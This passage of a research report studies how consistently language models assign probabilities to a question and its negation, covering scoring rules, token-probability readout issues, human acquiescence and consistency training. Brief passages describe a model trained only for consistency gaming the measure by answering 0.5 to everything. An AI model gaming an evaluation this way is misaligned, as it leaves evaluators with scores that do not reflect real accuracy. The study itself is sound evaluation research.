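The difference between the systems could have causes other than coherence. Probabilities near 0 and 1 leave less room for a gap, so a more confident model could look more coherent. Li and colleagues therefore compared the systems on the 253 pairs where Jev's p and Qwen's token-based p were within 0.10 of each other. On these pairs, Jev's gap was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257. The difference of 0.229 was the same as in the full sample.

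Misread double negatives don't explain Qwen's token gap. Leaving out "not contradiction" and "not negative", the two labels that are easy to misread, raised the gap from 0.293 to 0.385, so Qwen's answers disagreed less on those labels than on the others. The noise floor from repeated questions was also small, at 0.013 for Jev (a fifth of its gap) and 0.006 for Qwen's token probabilities on the 20 items that Li and colleagues repeated.

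The label with the highest p matched the reference label on 63.8 percent of items for Jev and 56.3 percent for Qwen's token probabilities, so Jev's coherence didn't come from giving the same uninformative answers to every item.

### Which question carries the error

The gap between a single pair of answers doesn't show which form of question produced the error, but averages over a whole set of three-label items can, even if none of the right answers are known. Exactly one label applies to each item, so the average probability should be 1/3 for "the label is X" and 2/3 for "the label is not X". Li and colleagues also asked about the complement without using "not", as "the label is either Y or Z", which should average 2/3 as well. The table shows how far each average was from its target.

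| Statement | Target | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities | Qwen, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.333 | +0.047 | −0.095 | +0.009 |
| The label is not X | 0.667 | +0.007 | −0.169 | +0.046 |
| The label is either Y or Z | 0.667 | −0.043 | −0.232 | not tested |

The first two rows add up to the signed gap, apart from rounding. Jev and Qwen's verbalized probabilities both have a signed gap of +0.054, but Jev's comes mostly from giving too much probability to the plain statements, and Qwen's from giving too much to the negated ones. Correcting the two systems would therefore mean adjusting their probabilities on different questions.

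Qwen's token probabilities for the complement were too low in all three forms of the question, and lowest for "either Y or Z", which contains no negation. Trouble with the word "not" therefore can't be the main explanation.

Li and colleagues added this analysis after seeing their main results, so its findings are more tentative than the gaps. Averages can also hide opposite errors here. Jev's error of +0.007 on negated statements combines +0.029 on ChaosNLI with −0.029 on PubMedQA. The method also works for ordinary true/false claims if the evaluator knows what share of them is true.

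### Where the gaps occur

Jev's gaps are largest when its confidence is low. They averaged 0.142 when p was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 when p was at least 0.4 from 0.5. Of the 31 pairs in which Jev answered "yes" to both questions, 22 were in the least confident group. Sending uncertain cases to a human would remove much of this inconsistency.

That would not work for Qwen's token probabilities, whose average gap was 0.296 in the least confident group and still 0.272 in the most confident one. The gaps were largest for the label "entailment", where Qwen's p averaged 0.11 and its n only 0.42. On average, Qwen assigned a low probability to the label applying, but also a probability below 0.5 to the label not applying.

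The two systems mostly agreed about which labels were likely, with a correlation of 0.87 between their values of p. The sizes of their gaps had a correlation of only 0.18, so one model's inconsistent pairs are a poor predictor of another's.

### Is it the negation, or any change of wording?

A large gap above the noise floor shows that a model's answers depend on how the question is worded, but any rewording might cause such a gap, not only a change of polarity. To find out, an evaluator needs a paraphrase control, which measures how far the answer moves when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. If wording only added a random error of the same typical size to every answer, the average gap would equal the average change under paraphrase, because each combines the errors of two answers.

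Li and colleagues had no such control, which they list as a limitation. The closest comparison in their data is between "not X" and "either Y or Z", which describe the same event. Jev's answers to the two descriptions differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its gap of 0.064. They also cite an audit of Jev on topic classification, published on GitHub, that found a gap of only 0.016, no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. So it's unclear whether Jev has any special problem with opposites. Qwen's token probabilities differed by 0.106 between the two descriptions, much less than their gap of 0.293.

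*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* includes a paraphrase control. In its simulation, each agent is a language model that reports the probability of a claim after seeing its own previous probability and those of its neighbors. To reverse a question, the researchers reversed the claim and replaced every probability in the prompt with its complement, so that a neighbor's 0.8 became 0.2. They wrote 24 small scenarios with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue, and a paraphrase of each statement. For Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, the disagreement between answers to the original and reversed questions was two to ten times as large as the change under paraphrase. For these three small models, at least, rewording alone does not explain the effect of reversing a question. A paraphrase may be easier for a model to handle than a reversal, though, so the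 ratio is only a rough guide.

The same researchers tested Qwen3-4B on 48 real fact-checking claims. Its mean signed gap was +0.349 on claims that fact-checkers had found supported and +0.025 on claims they had refuted. The mean absolute gap on the refuted claims was 0.287, so the model's answers to them were inconsistent, and the signed mean was near zero only because positive and negative gaps largely cancelled.

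### When the model is about to write something else

Token probabilities can also mislead when the model gives little probability to either answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.0006 and "no" 0.0004, with almost everything else on "The" because it is about to write a full sentence. Dividing the probability of "yes" by the sum of the two gives p = 0.6, the same result as if "yes" had a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4.

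Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found an extreme case. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked what share of readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. On 118 of 120 items, the most probable next token for Qwen3-4B was an answer letter, because the model had started to answer the quoted question. In one example, the five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about 5 in a trillion. Scores computed from these probabilities ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 49 percent of the time on average across three Qwen3 models, no better than chance. When the researchers began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the figure rose to 62 percent.

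P(True), which asks a model to judge its own answer, can fail in the same way. In lm-polygraph, a widely used library of confidence measures, the default version reads the raw probability of the word "True". On 500 trivia questions, three Qwen3 models were usually about to write an option label instead, and the measure did slightly worse than chance. Dividing the probability of "True" by the total for "True" and "False" raised the ranking figure to 86 percent, even though the two words together had almost no probability. A low total is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that the score is worthless.

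A complement pair is hardest to interpret when the answer words have a high total probability for one question and a low total for the other, because the gap may then reflect the format of the replies. Li and colleagues found that only 1.5 percent of Qwen's answers to the plain and negated questions had a total below 0.8, and excluding them made almost no difference. For "either Y or Z" questions, the share was 29.8 percent. Excluding those answers reduced the gap from 0.343 to 0.278, so part of Qwen's apparent difficulty with these questions came from the readout.

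An evaluator can catch most such problems by checking the total for each question, the most probable token overall, and a few of the model's unrestricted replies. If the model tends to open with something other than "yes" or "no", starting the reply for it can help, but the evaluator must then repeat these checks.

### How consistent people are

Human judgments provide a useful baseline, although the evidence on them is mixed. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, in which people judge the probability of a hypothesis A by comparing the strength of the evidence for it, s(A), with the strength of the evidence for its alternative B, s(B). The judged probability of A is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)) and that of B is s(B) / (s(A) + s(B)), so the two add up to 1.

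With three or more possibilities, however, the theory predicts that the separate judgments will sum to more than 1, because people who judge one possibility tend to lump the others together and undercount the evidence for them. Jev's answers fit this pattern, with an average sum of 1.14 over the three labels, but Qwen's token probabilities summed to 0.71. The theory also predicts that people will give the alternatives a higher probability when they are spelled out, as in "either Y or Z", than when they are described as "not X". Both systems gave the spelled-out version a lower probability.

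*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reviews experiments in which people came close to complementarity when the task was transparent and the negation explicit. It also analyzes data from 553 Americans who judged, shortly before the 2020 election, how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden each were to win certain states. The mean absolute gap was 0.248, even though the two questions appeared in the same block.

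This doesn't necessarily contradict support theory. A person whose answers sum to 1.25 for one state and 0.75 for another has a mean absolute gap of 0.25 and a signed gap of zero. Human carelessness alone could produce a large absolute gap, so it would be misleading to compare 0.248 with a model's signed gap.

In a related test, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign probability words a number from 0 to 100. The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" summed to about 96, against 85 in a benchmark built from 20 studies of people. For "probable" and "improbable", the sums were 91 for the models and 84 for people. The models were rating words rather than answering questions about events, but the sums show how far short of 100 a pair of answers would fall if "unlikely" were used as the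 opposite of "likely".

### Results for other models

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested seven older models on claims whose truth is uncertain, such as claims about differences between groups of people. GPT-4o wrote the claims and their negations, and the researchers checked them by hand. They compared three ways of getting a probability: asking for it directly, having the model reason step by step, and having the model generate arguments for and against the claim, from which a formula computed the probability. The table gives the share of pairs with a gap of more than 0.10 in either direction.

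| Model | Direct request | Step by step | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94% | 93% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 82% | 74% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 78% | 79% | 78% |
| Gemma 7B | 66% | 62% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 85% | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53% | 53% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 56% | 61% |

Reasoning step by step made little difference. Generating arguments helped Llama 3 and Gemma 2 and made Gemma 7B worse. These shares are unsigned, so they don't show which way any model leaned. They also aren't comparable with Jev's 19 percent, because Freedman and Toni chose claims that are hard to be sure about, and Jev's gaps were several times larger on uncertain items than on confident ones.

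GPT-5 did far better on the election questions. Imannezhad and colleagues gave it the same task as the 553 Americans, with one simulated participant for each real one, and its mean absolute gap was 0.00004. Li and colleagues cite this as evidence that other models may be more coherent than Qwen3.8-27B. But to imitate human memory, the researchers kept the seven most recent questions and answers in the prompt, and the six questions about single states came first. GPT-5 could therefore always see its answer about Trump when it answered about Biden, or the other way round. The questions also used "Biden wins" in place of "Trump does not win", so they contained no negation. The result shows that GPT-5 can keep an answer consistent with one already in its prompt, which is much easier than staying consistent across separate requests.

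Complementarity also did not guarantee coherence in general. In 18.8 percent of its judgments about two events both happening, GPT-5 gave the combination a higher probability than one of the events alone.

Andrews and Sarkar's stock questions provide better evidence that a model can be coherent across separate requests. They tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and measured incoherence as the profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked against the model's probabilities. It ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The 14 events formed seven complementary pairs, and a gap of g in any pair guarantees a profit of at least |g| / 2, so GPT-OSS-120B's average gap can't have been more than about 0.004. However, the prompt contained 60 days of returns from which a model could calculate its answer, so this result is weak evidence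 about questions that call for judgment.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests a closely related rule, the law of total probability, on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the newest models with published results on such a rule. Under this law, the probability of rain must equal the average of the probability of rain if a storm front arrives and the probability if it doesn't, weighted by how likely the front is to arrive. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the values implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. These errors are small, but a model could obey this law fairly well and still have trouble with negated questions, so these results can't replace a measurement of the polarity gap.

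*Latent Coherence* also separates errors that change when the question is reworded from errors that persist. A GLM model and a Gemini model had the same average error, 0.26 in log-odds (a scale that stretches differences between probabilities near 0 and 1). The persistent part was 0.28 for Gemini, clearly above zero, and 0.11 for GLM, not clearly different from zero.

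## Scoring a model on both versions of a question

An evaluator can compute the polarity gap without knowing the outcomes, but the gap doesn't measure how accurate either answer is. Once the outcomes are known, the evaluator can measure accuracy with a Brier score. The Brier score treats the two outcomes symmetrically, so a forecast of 0.2 for an event that happens gets the same score as a forecast of 0.8 for an event that doesn't. A model with a polarity gap will still get different scores on the two versions of a question, because it makes two different forecasts about the same event.

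### Symmetric and symmetrized scores

Resin (2023), in *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, calls a scoring rule symmetric if relabeling the outcomes, and moving their probabilities with them, leaves the score unchanged. The Brier score and the log score are both symmetric. The log score, also called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that happened.

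Under this definition, a forecast is a full set of probabilities that add up to 1. The model gives only one number for a yes/no question, and the evaluator fills in the other. If the model answers 0.2 to "Is A true?", the evaluator records a forecast of 0.2 for A and 0.8 for not A. If it answers 0.6 to "Is A not true?", the evaluator records 0.4 for A and 0.6 for not A. Symmetry guarantees that the order of the two outcomes won't affect the score of either forecast, but the two forecasts are different, so their scores can still differ.

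A symmetrized score, or two-way score, is the average of the model's scores on a question and on its opposite. The evaluator must ask both questions to compute it, whereas symmetry is a property of the scoring rule.

### Deriving the two-way score

Let y be 1 if A is true and 0 otherwise. The Brier score for "Is A true?" is (p − y)². For "Is A not true?" the correct answer is 1 − y, so the score is (n − (1 − y))². This equals ((1 − n) − y)², because squaring removes the sign. The answer to the negated question can therefore be scored as a second forecast for A, with probability 1 − n.

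The averaged estimate, s = (p + 1 − n) / 2, is halfway between the two forecasts for A. The polarity gap, g = p + n − 1, is the distance from 1 − n to p. So

p = s + g/2 and 1 − n = s − g/2.

Putting these into the two Brier scores and multiplying out gives

score on "Is A true?" = (s − y)² + g²/4 + g(s − y)

score on "Is A not true?" = (s − y)² + g²/4 − g(s − y).

The terms containing g(s − y) cancel in the average, which leaves

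two-way score = (s − y)² + g²/4.

This is the Brier score of the averaged estimate plus a penalty for the gap, and the penalty is the same whatever the outcome. For the fact-checker with answers of 0.7 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.3² / 4 = 0.0225. For Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities, which had a mean absolute gap of 0.293 in Li and colleagues' tests, the penalty must average at least 0.021. For comparison, the Brier scores of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested on stock questions ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, a spread of only 0.019.

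Forecasters already know the general principle. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system, points out that an average forecast gets a better Brier score than its component forecasts do on average. The two-way formula, the example below with models X and Y, and the condition for averaging to beat both wordings are derived here from the definitions, not taken from a paper. The calculations that apply the formula to published results were also done for this report.

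The two-way score is also strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. If A is true with probability f, the expected two-way score is

f(1 − f) + (s − f)² + g²/4.

The forecaster can't change f(1 − f). The other two terms are both zero only when s = f and g = 0, which means p = f and n = 1 − f. Under simpler scoring rules, other answers can also get the best possible score. If f is 0.2 and the evaluator scores only the averaged estimate, a model can get the best score by answering p = 0.4 and n = 1. If the evaluator scores only the gap, a model can get it by answering 0.5 to everything.

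### A ranking that depends on the wording

Suppose A is true in 20 percent of cases. Model X always answers p = 0.2 and n = 0.6, so its gap is −0.2 and its averaged estimate is 0.3. Model Y always answers p = 0.32 and n = 0.68, so it is coherent but less accurate about A.

| Brier score | "Is A true?" | "Is A not true?" | Two-way | Averaged estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.170 |
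| Model Y | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.174 |

X is perfectly calibrated on "Is A true?" but 20 points too low on "Is A not true?" An evaluator would rank X first after asking only "Is A true?" but Y first after asking only "Is A not true?" Y ranks first on the two-way score because that score includes a penalty of 0.01 for X's gap. If the evaluator averages X's answers before scoring them, the penalty disappears and X ranks first.

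Each of these rankings is right for a different use of the model. If a program will only ask "Is A true?", X is the better choice and its score of 0.160 is the relevant one. The two-way score is appropriate when either wording might come up, for example because users write their own questions. It makes sense to report both one-way scores next to it.

Two-way scoring also exposes habits that happen to pay off on a particular set of questions. A model that answered 0.2 to everything would tie with X on "Is A true?", but would score 0.520 on "Is A not true?" Its two-way score of 0.340 is far worse than the 0.25 it would get for answering 0.5 every time. Adding the opposite of every question means that "yes" is right exactly half the time, so a general tendency to answer "no" gains nothing. (Separating such a tendency from a mistaken view of how often events happen takes a further calculation.)

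Apparent underconfidence also depends on the wording. On "Is A true?", X favors "no" with 80 percent confidence and is right 80 percent of the time. On "Is A not true?", it favors "yes" with only 60 percent confidence but is still right 80 percent of the time, so it seems underconfident by 20 points. Y seems underconfident by 12 points on both versions.

When a model's two answers favor the same side, its confidence on the question where it favors "yes" equals its confidence on the other question plus g. A lean toward "no" therefore makes the model look less confident where it favors "yes", and a lean toward "yes" makes it look more confident there. If a test finds that a model is underconfident, this could be partly because of how often the test's wording made "yes" the answer the model favored.

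### Averaging as a correction

Averaging the two answers requires no knowledge of the outcomes. On every pair, the averaged estimate's Brier score is better than the mean of the two one-way scores by exactly g²/4, so averaging is always at least as good, in expectation, as choosing a wording at random. (A similar formula appears in methods that read confidence from a model's internal activations.)

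Averaging may still be worse than using the better wording. X, for example, scores 0.160 with its better wording and 0.170 with the average. For a model that always gives the same two answers, the average beats both wordings only if the true frequency is in the middle half of the range between p and 1 − n. X's range is 0.2 to 0.4, so the true frequency would have to be between 0.25 and 0.35, but it is 0.2. An evaluator who knows enough outcomes can find out which wording is better and use only that one, or give it more weight.

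*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* reports the numbers needed to try this on real forecasts. GPT-5.1, with access to web search, forecast 1,587 events from ForecastBench, a benchmark whose questions come from prediction markets and public datasets. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the complements. The Brier score was 0.1517 on the original questions and 0.1765 on the complements, so the two-way score was 0.1641. The mean squared gap was 0.0468, and subtracting a quarter of it from the two-way score gives about 0.152 for the averaged estimate. Averaging would therefore have been much better than using the complements alone but no better than using the original questions alone, and it requires twice as many forecasts.

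Repeating the original question was a better use of extra requests. The average of ten runs scored 0.1417, or 6.6 percent better than a single run. Averaging reduces random variation but not a consistent bias, because every run shares that bias.

Averaging ten runs of each question reduced the mean squared gap from 0.0468 to 0.0112, which suggests that much of the gap was random. If the runs were independent, averaging would divide the random part by ten and leave the persistent part unchanged. That implies a random part of about 0.040 and a persistent part of about 0.007, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.085. Noise would then account for about 85 percent of the squared gap in single runs, whereas it contributed little in the tests of small models. GPT-5.1 searched for news separately in each run, which may explain much of the difference. An evaluator who compared single runs would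 have greatly overstated how inconsistently GPT-5.1 handles opposite versions of a question.

### The log score and the arbitrageur's profit

A similar formula holds for the log score. It follows from results in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), derived by imagining a trader who bets against inconsistent forecasts. The forecasts p and n are the market's starting prices for A and not A. A trader who moves the price of a claim from a to b earns log b − log a if the claim is true, and log(1 − b) − log(1 − a) if it is false.

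The trader moves the price of A to q and the price of not A to 1 − q, so that they add up to 1. The total profit is

2 log q − log p − log(1 − n) if A is true, and

2 log(1 − q) − log(1 − p) − log n if A is false.

The trader guarantees the largest profit by choosing q so that these two amounts are equal. The solution is to average the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), of the two forecasts for A, which are p and 1 − n. This gives

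q = √(p(1 − n)) / [√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)],

and the guaranteed profit, which Paleka and colleagues call the arbitrage violation, is

V = −2 log[√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)].

For X, the two square roots are 0.283 and 0.693. They sum to 0.976, so q is about 0.29, close to the ordinary average of 0.30. V is about 0.049 with natural logarithms.

The profit is also the total log loss of the two original answers minus twice the log loss of q. Rearranging this gives

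mean log loss of the two answers = log loss of q + V/2,

so V/2 has the same role here as g²/4 has in the Brier score. X's log loss is 0.500 on "Is A true?" and 0.592 on "Is A not true?" Their mean is 0.546, of which the penalty makes up 0.025. Y scores 0.536 on both questions, so switching from the Brier score to the log score does not stop the ranking from depending on the wording.

V and the Brier penalty differ most when probabilities are near 0 or 1. Paleka and colleagues compare the answers 0.5 and 0.6 with the answers 0.89 and 0.01. Each pair's sum is 0.1 away from 1, so both have a Brier penalty of 0.0025, but V is 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. The larger penalty for the second pair is desirable only if the difference between probabilities of 1 and 11 percent matters for the application.

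The choice also affects the combined estimate. If the two forecasts for A are 0.01 and 0.30, the ordinary average is 0.155, but averaging the log-odds gives 0.062. If one forecast is exactly 0, the log-odds average is also 0, unless the other is 1, which makes the average undefined. This is a real risk with verbalized confidence, so the evaluator should replace answers of 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme ones before averaging.

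Andrews and Sarkar also report a guaranteed profit, from arbitrage, but it is not comparable with V. Their bettor trades at fixed prices with a limited stake and would earn |g| / 2 = 0.10 from X, about twice X's V.

### Are consistent models more accurate?

V can be computed before anyone knows the outcome, so it would be useful if it predicted accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this with eight models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 in three sizes, o1-mini and o1-preview. Several forecast both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Of the questions, 242 came from prediction markets, and a language model wrote the other 1,000 from news articles.

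The researchers applied ten consistency checks, including ones for negation, paraphrases, combinations of events and conditional probabilities. They requested each forecast separately and used a language model to reject negated questions whose detailed criteria were not true opposites of the original's. A set of forecasts failed a check if V was at least 0.01. For negation, V is about 0.01 when a model gives a probability of 0.5 for a question and 0.6 for its negation.

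By this standard, o1-mini failed 58 percent of negation checks on the market questions and 52 percent on the news questions. It also failed 56 and 53 percent of the paraphrase checks, so its answers were unstable under both kinds of rewording, with little sign of a particular problem with negation. GPT-4o mini did have more trouble with negation on the news questions, failing 43 percent of negation checks and 27 percent of paraphrase checks.

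The next table gives the correlation across forecasters between the average V and the Brier score. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional probability check tests whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both. It tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions, while the negation check did so on only one. A second measure of inconsistency compares the gap with the sampling error of a forecaster who simulates the future 400 times. It gave similar results for negation, with correlations of 0.67 and −0.13 on the two sets.

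These correlations come from at most 14 forecasters, because Paleka and colleagues left out any that did worse than answering 0.5 to everything. With so few, the correlation of −0.36 could easily be due to chance. Some of the positive correlation exists because better models tend to be better at everything. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38.

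Andrews and Sarkar found a much closer relationship between incoherence and Brier score in their newer set of 15 models, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Incoherence also separated the models more clearly than accuracy did, with a statistically clear difference in 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 for accuracy. But their measure covers all the logical relations among 14 events, not just complements, and all the questions were about one-day stock returns. Several of the models may also have been trained on data from the period they were forecasting, which could have affected their accuracy.

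These results support using broad coherence, but not the polarity gap alone, as a rough guide to which models forecast well.

### Does enforcing consistency improve forecasts?

Making a model's answers consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, even if consistent models tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini. Their program asked for the probability of an event and of its negation, averaged the log-odds, and used the result as the new forecast. They then repeated the procedure on the new forecasts, applying it up to four times in all. The results for news questions were as follows.

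| | GPT-4o mini alone | Procedure applied once | Applied four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average V, negation | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Negation checks failed | 43% | 33% | 9% |
| Average V, all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.204 | 0.201 |

One round did not fully remove the gap because the program handled each question from scratch. To forecast the negated question, it combined that question with a negation of the negation, which is a new question with its own wording.

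The procedure nearly eliminated inconsistency between opposites, but overall inconsistency went up and accuracy went down. For instance, the average V for the conditional probability check rose from 0.062 to 0.131. Combining each question with a paraphrase instead improved the Brier score from 0.185 to between 0.174 and 0.176. This contrast fits the example of model X. GPT-4o mini's answers to paraphrases were probably about as good as its original answers, so combining the two mostly removed noise. Its answers to negated questions were probably worse, so combining them with the originals added their errors.

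Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model trained only to be consistent could learn to exploit the measure. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to everything passes the negation check, the paraphrase check and one of the checks on conditional probabilities.

Training a model for accuracy instead can also make it more consistent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 questions generated from news articles, rewarding it for accurate answers with well-judged probabilities. After this training, the model did much better on consistency checks for long-term forecasts. The training questions were open-ended, usually with a name or place as the answer, so the model got no direct practice in answering a yes/no question and its opposite. But better overall consistency doesn't necessarily mean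 a smaller polarity gap, since GPT-4o mini's results on negation and on the full set of checks moved in opposite directions.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes adding a penalty for incoherence to a model's training, which would not require known outcomes. A model could easily satisfy this penalty by always answering 0.5, so the penalty would have to be combined with a reward for accuracy.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* combines the two and gets better results. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts. For each event, Qwen read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for about seven related questions, including the complement. Its training rewarded accuracy on the original questions, consistency within each group, and closeness to GPT-5.1's numbers.

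| | GPT-5.1 | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, original questions | 0.1517 | 0.1375 |
| Brier score, complements | 0.1765 | 0.1411 |
| Mean squared gap | 0.0468 | 0.0052 |

The two-way score improved from 0.164 to 0.139. According to the two-way formula, about 40 percent of this improvement came from the smaller gap and the rest from improvements in the averaged estimates. Evaluating only the original questions would have shown a 9 percent improvement and missed the 20 percent improvement on the complements.

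However, the push for consistency doesn't seem to explain why the original forecasts became more accurate. When the researchers removed the consistency reward, the Brier score on the original questions improved by 9.7 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for the full method. When they replaced the related questions with ten runs of the same question, it improved by 8.9 percent. Neither difference from the full method was statistically significant. When they removed GPT-5.1's reasoning from the input, the score improved by only 2.7 percent, so most of the gain seems to depend on that reasoning.

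Two methods that used only the questions and the forecast probabilities support this reading. The first made the smallest changes that satisfied every rule, which for a single complement pair is the same as taking the averaged estimate. It improved the Brier score by 2.8 percent. In the second, GPT-5.1 revised each group of its own forecasts without access to its earlier reasoning. The revised forecasts were perfectly consistent, but their Brier score was 4 percent worse.

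The paper's explanation is that a contradiction shows that something is wrong but not which number to change. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least 5 points. Changing both to 45 percent makes them consistent. If the true chances are 50 and 40 percent, the change improves both forecasts. If they are 40 and 30 percent, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it wrong.

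### Scoring both polarities against exact probabilities

Real events either happen or don't, so it takes many questions to show whether 0.2 or 0.3 was the better forecast. Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, avoid this problem by using artificial tasks whose correct probabilities they can compute exactly. In their benchmark, F-ICL, published in August 2026, a hidden program turns strings of 0s and 1s into other strings. In one type of task, the model receives part of the program's output and gives the probabilities that a 0, a 1 or the end of the string comes next. In another, it receives several inputs with their outputs and predicts the output for a new input.

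To compute the correct probabilities, Ozelim and Zenil listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a tiny programming language, giving shorter programs more weight. For each task, they discarded the programs that didn't fit what the model had been shown. The probability of a continuation is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that produce it.

This reference originally had a polarity bias toward 0. The programs start with a memory full of 0s, so outputting a 0 takes less code than outputting a 1, and the probability that the first output was a 1 was only 0.278. A model that tended to predict 0s would have scored well for the wrong reason, like a model that leans toward "no" on questions about events that rarely happen.

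Ozelim and Zenil adjusted the reference to treat 0s and 1s identically and gave every task a twin with the 0s and 1s swapped. The reference provably scores the same on a task and its twin, so any difference between a model's scores must come from the model. Evaluators can't be as sure with ordinary questions, because the negated version may also be harder to understand. But because polarity in this benchmark is only a choice of symbols, the benchmark can't measure how models handle the word "not".

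Ozelim and Zenil found that more accurate models don't necessarily give better probabilities. They tested 105 configurations of models, including frontier systems, ranging from 0.8 billion to 675 billion parameters. The best answered 92 percent of queries correctly. But of the 46 configurations whose probabilities were available, 45 were further from the reference than a predictor that gives 0, 1 and the end of the string equal probabilities at every step. Larger models were more accurate but no closer to the reference.

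The prompt does not describe the programming language or the extra weight on short programs, so some of this distance may reflect different but reasonable expectations about what a hidden program would do. Swapping 0s and 1s removes one arbitrary bias from the reference, but the reference still gives extra weight to programs that are short in this language.

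## Finding what pulls the answers toward yes or no

A polarity gap shows that a model's two answers are inconsistent, but not why. The model may misread "not", be biased toward the word "no" or toward whichever answer the prompt lists last, or default to "no" when it lacks the answer. These causes can all produce the same gap, but they need different fixes. For example, swapping the order of the listed answers doesn't correct a bias toward a particular word.

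### Acquiescence in people

Survey respondents tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, a tendency known as acquiescence bias. In 1999 the survey researcher Jon Krosnick estimated its average size at about 10 percent. Across seven studies that asked about both a statement and its reversal, 22 percent of people agreed with both and 10 percent disagreed with both. If agreeing counts as 1 and disagreeing as 0, the average polarity gap is 0.22 − 0.10 = +0.12.

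Researchers have suggested that some people agree by temperament, some out of deference to the interviewer, and others to save effort. People look for reasons to agree first, and a tired or uninterested person may stop there. People who guess on true/false questions also say "true" more often than "false". Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the same habit.

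### From A/B questions to yes/no questions

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this guess on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o. The 7,595 questions were about legal texts. They asked, for example, whether a sentence defines a term or whether a clause limits liability. Seven of the nine tasks were in English, one in German and one in Polish. Each question had five wordings.

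| Wording | Example | Meaning of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | What kind of clause is this, "Valid" or "Void"? | (not an option) |
| Yes/no | Is this clause valid? | Void |
| Agree | Do you agree that this clause is valid? | Void |
| Negated | Don't you agree that this clause is valid? | Ambiguous |
| Disagree | Do you disagree that this clause is valid? | Valid |

In English, all five models said "yes" to the second wording less often than they chose "Valid" (option A) in the first, the opposite of what acquiescence would produce.

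| Model | Chose option B, neutral wording | Said "no", yes/no wording | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 41% | 190% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 62% | 203% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12% | 29% | 144% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 63% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 70% |

The other languages had no clear pattern. In German, "no" became much more common for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral, changed little for Gemma and Llama-3.3-70B, and fell by 24 percent for GPT-4o. In Polish, "no" became more common for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. The largest increase was 536 percent, for Gemma in Polish, but it started from a low share, with "no" going from 4 to 27 percent of the answers.

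With the "disagree" wording in English, four of the five models said "no" more often than they had chosen option B on the neutral questions. Braun concluded that the models lean toward the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. But "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so it should be compared with option A. All five models said "no" less often than they had chosen option A. Mistral, for example, chose option A on 80 percent of the neutral questions but said "no" to only 22 percent of the "disagree" questions.

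"Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" also form a pair, so one can calculate average polarity gaps from Braun's counts.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral Small 24B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +0.26 | +0.20 | +0.28 | +0.30 | −0.02 |
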